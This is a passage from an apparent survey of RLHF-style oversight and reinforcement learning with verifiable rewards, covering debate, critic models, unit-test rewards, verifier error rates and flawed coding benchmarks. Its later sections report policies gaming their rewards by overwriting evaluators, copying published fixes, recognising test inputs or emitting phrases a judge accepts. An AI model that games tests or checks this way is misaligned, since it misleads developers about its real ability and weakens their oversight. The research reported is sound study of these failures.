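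Other studies with model judges suggest that the benefit depends on how the judge's ability compares with the debaters'. Carro and colleagues report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

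### Can checking keep pace?

The argument for assisted review is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this example and proves that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. Saunders and colleagues extend the argument to critiques, since confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. If stronger models find the problems and people only confirm them, reviewers could supervise work they couldn't have produced or criticised by themselves.

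The argument works better for showing that an answer is wrong than for showing that it is right. One failing input proves that the merging function is faulty, but a handful of passing inputs doesn't prove it correct, so a reviewer can't conclude much when a critic finds no errors. Checking also needs a standard, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that verification is easy only once someone has written the specification, which is itself production work. Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work showing that the assumption that it is easier is fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and other work documenting cases where models generate better than they verify.

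Sceptics also doubt that the critic will find the faults that matter. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that debate between models with the same biases tends to end in agreement. OpenAI trained CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in its study from the same checkpoint, so they probably miss some of the same faults. Even a critic that detects a fault may fail to convey it to the reviewer. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could recognise poor answers better than they could explain their faults, with no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

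Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that reviewers who receive a convincing explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Jain and colleagues' raters did follow wrong verdicts, but not when they saw only the evidence. Assistance is therefore best supported when it gives people something they can check themselves, such as a quotation or a failing input, and least supported when they have to trust a conclusion.

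Such help may not keep up with stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code, in which success rates fell as the supervised model became stronger. The studies of assisted human reviewers by Saunders, McAleese, Jain, Carro and their colleagues also measured only the quality of the reviews. They didn't train a policy on the assisted judgements to see whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which RLHF would reinforce.

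## How do unit tests and other automated checks become a reward?

A program can apply a test writer's standard to every rollout, whereas reviewers judge one answer at a time. Such a program is called a verifier, and using its results as rewards to train a model is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from the Tülu 3 training recipe.

Only the grading is automatic. People choose the problem, work out the reference answer, write the tests and build the software in which the policy works. Even when a model writes the tests, they need to be checked against an outside standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes how the company did this for 7,655 programming problems from two contest websites that don't publish their tests. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests, which DeepSeek checked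 against solutions already known to be correct or faulty. It discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, then selected the ones that caught faulty solutions.

### From an answer to a verdict

In mathematics, the prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A verifier program then extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and checks whether it equals a reference answer. "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings but the same number, so the check may need numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra, as *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explains (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used 26,000 maths questions of this kind, but left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

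For code, the verifier extracts the program from the answer, runs it on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. A crash counts as a failure. Contest tests also include very large inputs, so a program that is correct but too slow fails as well. Five tests for the interval-merging function might look like this:

| Input | Expected output | Fault that the test catches |
|---|---|---|
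| [1,4], [2,6] | [1,6] | No merging at all |
| [1,3], [3,5] | [1,5] | "Less than" instead of "less than or equal to" |
| [1,2], [4,5] | [1,2], [4,5] | Merging everything |
| [4,6], [1,5] | [1,6] | No sorting |
| [1,10], [2,3] | [1,10] | Taking the second interval's end instead of the later end |

Each row tests for a mistake that somebody thought of, but the suite still misses one. Every input contains exactly two intervals, so a function that ignores any after the second would pass all five tests.

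A formal proof can close such holes. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Someone states a claim in Lean, the policy writes a proof, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. For the merging function, the claim could be that the output covers exactly the same points as the input and that no two output intervals share a point. A valid proof would cover lists of any length. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. For example, if the claim allowed two output intervals to share one point, the version with the wrong comparison sign would satisfy it.

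### All of the tests or a share of them

If a function is run against five tests, the five results have to be combined into one number for training. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 only if the function passes every test. DeepSeek set passing every test as the goal for its bug-fixing tasks. The alternative is to use the share of tests passed as the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) did this for 374 simple Python problems with three tests each.

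Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the merging function. The last two columns show the advantage of each version under GRPO.

| Version | Copies | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 | +2.65 | +1.38 |
| Wrong comparison sign | 3 | 4 | −0.38 | +0.64 |
| Wrong sign and no sorting | 2 | 3 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Returns the input unchanged | 2 | 1 | −0.38 | −1.56 |

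The all-or-nothing reward gives a near miss the same score as a function that does nothing. Using the share of tests passed as the reward separates them, but it also gives the version with the wrong sign a positive advantage, so this update makes a known fault more likely. That advantage turns negative only once the group's average reward rises above 0.8.

Partial credit is most useful when the policy can't yet solve the task. If a fourth copy with the wrong sign replaced the correct version, the all-or-nothing reward would be zero for the whole group and the policy would learn nothing. With partial credit, the four near misses would get +0.82 and the two functions that do nothing −1.63. But the policy may learn to pass only the easy tests. The number of tests of each kind also matters. With 20 clear overlaps and one touching pair, a function with the wrong sign would still get 95% of the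 reward.

Partial credit can also make a model look better than it is. In the study by Plesner and colleagues, training raised the average reward of Qwen3 8B, a small model, from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900 on problems held back for validation. But at best, a single attempt passed all three tests only about 81% of the time.

### Fixing a bug without breaking anything

Many coding tasks start from an existing project. Suppose the merging function belongs to a calendar program, and a user reports that back-to-back meetings appear as separate blocks. The policy gets the report, the project's files as they were before the fix, and tools for editing and running code. Barber and Denain, who conducted the Epoch AI interviews with task builders and researchers, describe two groups of tests for these tasks. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while "pass-to-pass" tests already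 pass and must still pass afterward.

In this example, the test on the touching pair is the fail-to-pass test, and the other four are pass-to-pass tests. If a policy made the function merge everything, it would fix the reported bug, but the function would fail the test on [1,2] and [4,5] because it would combine two meetings with free time between them.

DeepSeek took 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for them, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor. Coding environments have since become more realistic. Barber and Denain heard of some that include an issue tracker and a code editor. Other environments imitate commercial software, such as a copy of Airbnb in which the policy must find the cheapest two-bedroom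 listing for certain dates. Both the copy and the grader have to work correctly, and one researcher complained that many are too buggy to be useful.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. For an all-or-nothing task that the policy solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both a success and a failure is

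1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with a pass rate of zero may be hard or impossible, and a builder can check by asking another person to solve it without seeing the solution. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, since the policy may start to solve the hardest ones after some training. The same person suggested dropping tasks at around 70%. Groups at 70% still nearly always contain both passes and failures, as the table shows, so the reason to drop them is presumably that the policy has less left to learn from them.

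*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports training on problems of medium difficulty. Among training sets with the same number of rollouts, these problems gave the best average over five maths benchmarks in all three model settings. Difficulty here depends on both the task and the policy, so builders have to measure it again as the policy improves.

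### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using such rewards to train R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and used GRPO to train it on maths, coding and logic problems without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

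At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Rules determined the reward for each answer. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The policy's answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although the rules did not directly reward these changes. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

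R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on writing and general questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning, and reward models for general requests. The AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%. The score rose from 46.6 to 83.3 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and from 24.7 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general prompts. Automated checks had already produced nearly all of the final model's accuracy on AIME, but they did much less to make it useful as an assistant.

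Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, conclude that the key to such reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, not large-scale human annotation. People also wrote the questions and reference answers, but in this case much of that work already existed as exams, contests and bug reports.

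Gupta and Joshi report that by late 2026 RLVR was the basis of most open reasoning models and was spreading to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where developers use written criteria and LLM judges instead of fixed answers. Barber and Denain found growing interest in long tasks with many steps. One of their interviewees thought that maths might be shrinking as a training area, and another said that maths training transfers less well to other abilities. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites similar evidence that the reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general questions than with checkable problems.

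### New ability or better odds?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't, or it may have become more reliable at finding solutions that the base model already found occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems even when both models get hundreds of attempts.

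Yue and colleagues found the opposite in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

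Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 15.5% with one attempt per problem and 86% with 128, because it will almost certainly solve A and has a 72% chance of solving B. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, the average rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 128. Only about 8% of groups of eight attempts at B contain a success, so training can rarely reinforce one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method that protects problems like B, and reports that most of the method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve.

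By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, beat its base model whether the two were given few attempts or many.

Critics object that pass@k counts correct answers that come from faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, and found that trained models showed gains at every number of attempts. The objection is serious for a contest like AIME, where guessing whole numbers at random would produce the right answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Lucky guesses explain less of the coding results, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one soundly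 reasoned solution for 24 of the 25.

Other researchers accept the falling pass@k but explain it differently. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to overtraining and reports that some problems outside the base model's reach became solvable during training. Some of that could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might then succeed in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, since updating only on the hardest prompts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) could reconcile the findings, as it reports that models improve on hard problems but lose the ability to solve some easy ones, which hides the gain.

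Longer training may also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes the ProRL project, in which prolonged training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but gains levelled off on others. Yue and colleagues left open whether the trained model could eventually overtake the base model with more training. When they raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model when both were given many attempts.

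Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs the model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that rose from close to zero early in training to clearly positive at the end. These studies measure different things, so both could be right.

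A model can't learn from successes it never has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some outside structure to overcome this, and proposes a curriculum. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more broadly that reinforcement learning can help create ability when developers combine the reward with search, interaction or new information. On the present evidence, short training runs on small models mostly make solutions the base model could already produce more likely, but the claim that the base model sets a fixed limit is too strong. Even when training adds no new ability, raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 90% is a large improvement for a user who asks a question once.

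### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on maths benchmarks even when the reward was random, depended only on the format, or favoured wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about which answer is correct, so the improvement must have come from something else. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this training prompts the model to retrieve answers it had memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, which limits how far one update can usefully shift a token's probability. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are.

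In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained another language model, OLMo-2, with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour by itself, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

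A higher score for Qwen2.5-Math is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier, unless the researchers also run the same training with random rewards. Memorisation also complicates the pass@k results, because a base model that has memorised an answer is likely to produce it at least once in hundreds of attempts. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding and also tested a Llama model, so memorisation by Qwen models is unlikely to explain all of it.

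DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, suggests that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. The web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of maths and code, along with many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this exposure enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

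### What a passing test leaves out

Two interval-merging functions can pass the same five tests and both earn a reward of 1, even if one is short and clear and the other is full of hard-to-follow nested loops. A test with a million intervals would expose a slow function, but no comparable test shows whether another programmer could safely change the code next year. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better design trade-offs.

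Developers can sometimes measure part of a quality that other automated checks miss and add it to the reward. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find text in one language easier to read. The reward doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear, so a confusing answer entirely in the intended language would still get full marks for language.

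Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. The problem is worst for multiple-choice questions, which made up all 22,000 science questions in DeepSeek's training data. With four to eight options, a random guess was right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and training then reinforced whatever reasoning came before a correct guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that turning them into open questions reduces lucky guesses but removes the wrong options that people wrote to catch typical mistakes. Open answers don't guarantee sound reasoning either. When Yue and colleagues read a trained model's solutions to six AIME problems that it rarely got right, they found correct reasoning for only four.

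## What happens when an automated check is wrong?

An automated check, or verifier, can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate, ρ+, is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate, ρ−, is the share of correct answers that earn none.

Both errors can occur in the interval-merging task. A function that ignores every interval after the second passes all five tests from the previous section, which is a false positive. A false negative can occur if the prompt says only "merge overlapping intervals". The test that expects [1,3] and [3,5] to become [1,5] then rejects every function that keeps them apart, although that is a reasonable reading of the request. If four of eight rollouts merge these intervals and four keep them apart, the latter four get an advantage of −1.00, and the policy learns to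 guess what the test writer meant. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that intervals that share an endpoint should be merged would prevent this.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that the verifier makes its errors at random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ρ−, and a wrong answer with probability ρ+. The policy learns from the gap between the two:

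J = (1 − ρ−) − ρ+ = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Suppose a check gives a reward of 1 to answers it passes and 0 to answers it rejects. If it passes 10% of wrong answers (ρ+ = 0.1) and rejects 30% of correct ones (ρ− = 0.3), correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.6. Statisticians call J Youden's index.

In a group of eight functions with two correct ones, a perfect check gives a mean reward of 0.25. A correct function scores 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one 0.25 below it. With the faulty check, the mean is still 0.25 on average (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1), but a correct function averages only 0.45 above it and a wrong one 0.15 below, which is 60% of the original differences. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only when the advantage is the reward minus the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which errors can change too, although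 it stays at 0.433 in this example.

When J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so the policy learns nothing from it. When J is below zero, wrong answers get more reward on average than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

### How often checks are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, they accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on maths problems, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms. An audit of about 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't an estimate of ρ−, the share of correct answers that are rejected.

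The survey gives both rates for three checks. The first two were tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the third on other data with artificially corrupted wrong answers.

| Check | ρ+ | ρ− | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Small changes to a rule-based checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find false negatives without human judges. The auditor rewrites the reference answer without changing its meaning and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of this type in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one configuration, differences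 in spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

Test suites for code more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests leave most inputs untried. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measured pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. On larger software tasks, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. An ordinary model that wasn't searching for such patches would produce them on fewer tasks.

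Language models that judge answers can accept text with no answer in it. When a response was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models are old by now, but the survey found that larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting such responses.

Almost all of these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but the model's answers change during training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

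### Tests that people wrote and approved

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a clean set of tasks. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Each task comes from a real project and includes the tests that the project's developers wrote for the original fix. The model doesn't see these tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that the task description didn't mention, so a valid fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the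 tests covered behaviour the description left out. For example, one original change had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to re-examine tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working separately with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to report tests that let incomplete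 fixes through, which they picked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two estimates are compatible because "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken".

Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share of sound tasks in either of OpenAI's counts, so they must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and memorization may explain more. In the earlier audit, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the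 projects' histories.

Both are benchmarks, but developers also make training tasks from bug reports and project tests, usually with less review. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, training rewards the policy for remembering the name from the original project or guessing it correctly.

### Random errors mostly slow training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the J formula by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

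| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and got much worse when J was slightly negative. The paper's theory also predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but that a lower J takes longer to reach it. At J = 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as with an error-free check. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues also show that the prediction changes when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leads to lower final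 accuracy.

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper's formula suggests why. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every problem had the starting pass rate of 12.8%, that standard deviation would be 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives. The same difference in reward between correct and wrong answers therefore leads to a larger update when the errors are false negatives.

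Plesner and colleagues used larger models and simpler problems. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result in some groups of rollouts. With Qwen3 8B, flipping 20% of groups (J = 0.6) reduced validation reward by less than one percentage point, and flipping 30% reduced it by about two. The 95% interval for the 20% condition runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible. Performance dropped substantially when they flipped 40% or more.

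Random errors lowered the reward more when they affected individual rollouts than when they affected whole groups. Qwen3 8B's best validation reward was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when the results of 10% of groups were flipped, and 0.864 when the results of 10% of individual rollouts were flipped. The last figure comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Flipping a whole group reverses its update, which the correct groups outweigh, but flipping a single result can create an update where there should be none. For example, if all eight functions in a group are correct and the check rejects one at random, that function gets an advantage of −2.65.

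Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and one Qwen family may have memorised part of MATH-500. The results showing high tolerance may not carry over to other models.

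### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers make the same mistake each time they see the same kind of answer. If the policy can reliably produce that kind of answer, the verifier's error rate before training no longer predicts much.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into an automated checker, one at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the true answer. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

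False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, did little lasting harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and nearly all answers were in English at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

False positives could stop or reverse learning. When the checker accepted answers that were close but not correct, the policy was earning a reward on almost every rollout by about step 50, so it had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stalled. When the researchers halved the accepted range to cover only answers on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

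They also made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was a polite opening and fell to 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model could put the polite word before ordinary, mostly correct working, but to produce the language's name it began to write imitation code and make up the output.

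Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. In the group with two correct functions at +1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58, a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong function has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong functions has a value of −0.58. Triggers that were common before training and had a negative value led to collapse. Those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because the policy seldom produced them and the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

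These faults were planted in an arithmetic task, but verifiers without planted faults have failed in the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase that its LLM judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### The leaky-test experiment

Weak test suites also repeat their errors, since the same wrong program passes every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) measured how this affects training, using 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks with about three tests each. One set of models trained on these original tests, and the other on a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

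With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the main model, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger test set did. On held-out problems, the models trained on the larger test set scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before seeing any results, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless. Both versions improved by two to three points on the held-out MBPP problems. So the weak tests made the policy look better than it was, but they hardly affected what it learned.

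Zhang found no sign that the policy learned to exploit the holes in the test suites. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed flat throughout training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. That fits the results on planted triggers. A planted keyword earns the reward on every problem, but a hole in a test suite usually lets through a particular wrong program on a particular problem, which the policy can't reuse on other problems.

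Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results. All three are very small by current standards, and 400 steps is a short run. Zhang explicitly leaves open the possibility that a stronger policy trained for longer might find flaws in the check that these models missed.

### Cheating on the tests

In some coding environments, a policy can also reach the tests or material that gives away the solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned policies that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the project, which contained the fix. Other policies interfere with the program that runs the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs. According to Barber and Denain, models had become better at not cheating over the previous year, but preventing cheating was still a top priority.

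Cheating doesn't always appear as soon as it is possible. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its first attempts failed and it went back to honest solutions, but later it tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and could solve only 1.2% of the problems.

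A policy can also learn to cheat from its training examples. In another of these studies, six models first imitated a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped this step, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stalled. The choice of task matters too, because a policy that sometimes solves the task honestly can earn the reward without cheating.

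The effects may reach beyond coding. Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, as evidence that reward hacking can generalise to broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour outside the task on which the model learned to cheat. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang argues that they lack the element of cheating that the wider effect depends on. If so, an accidental false positive and a deliberate trick carry different risks even when they earn the same reward, but Zhang's experiment didn't test this.

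A low rate of cheating does not prove that the problem is gone, either. Zhang also cites an experiment in which the rate fell to 3% once the reward was accurate, but the model could still cheat.

### Remedies and their limits

Adding tests can reduce false positives, but it can also introduce new errors. In Zhang's experiment, the larger test set removed the inflated reward but improved the model's ability only a little. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. Tests written by language models can be even worse. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests in one study were defective and rejected the reference solution.

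Adding tests only where they are needed takes less work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted well which problems would later have false positives that earned rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

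Hidden tests stop the policy from copying expected outputs or editing the checks. In one set of software tasks, making graders harder to tamper with cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate solutions. But a hidden test can still be wrong, and many of the faulty SWE-bench tests were unfair because they enforced requirements that the model couldn't see. Wen and colleagues also showed that a policy can learn to write faulty programs that pass tests it never reads.

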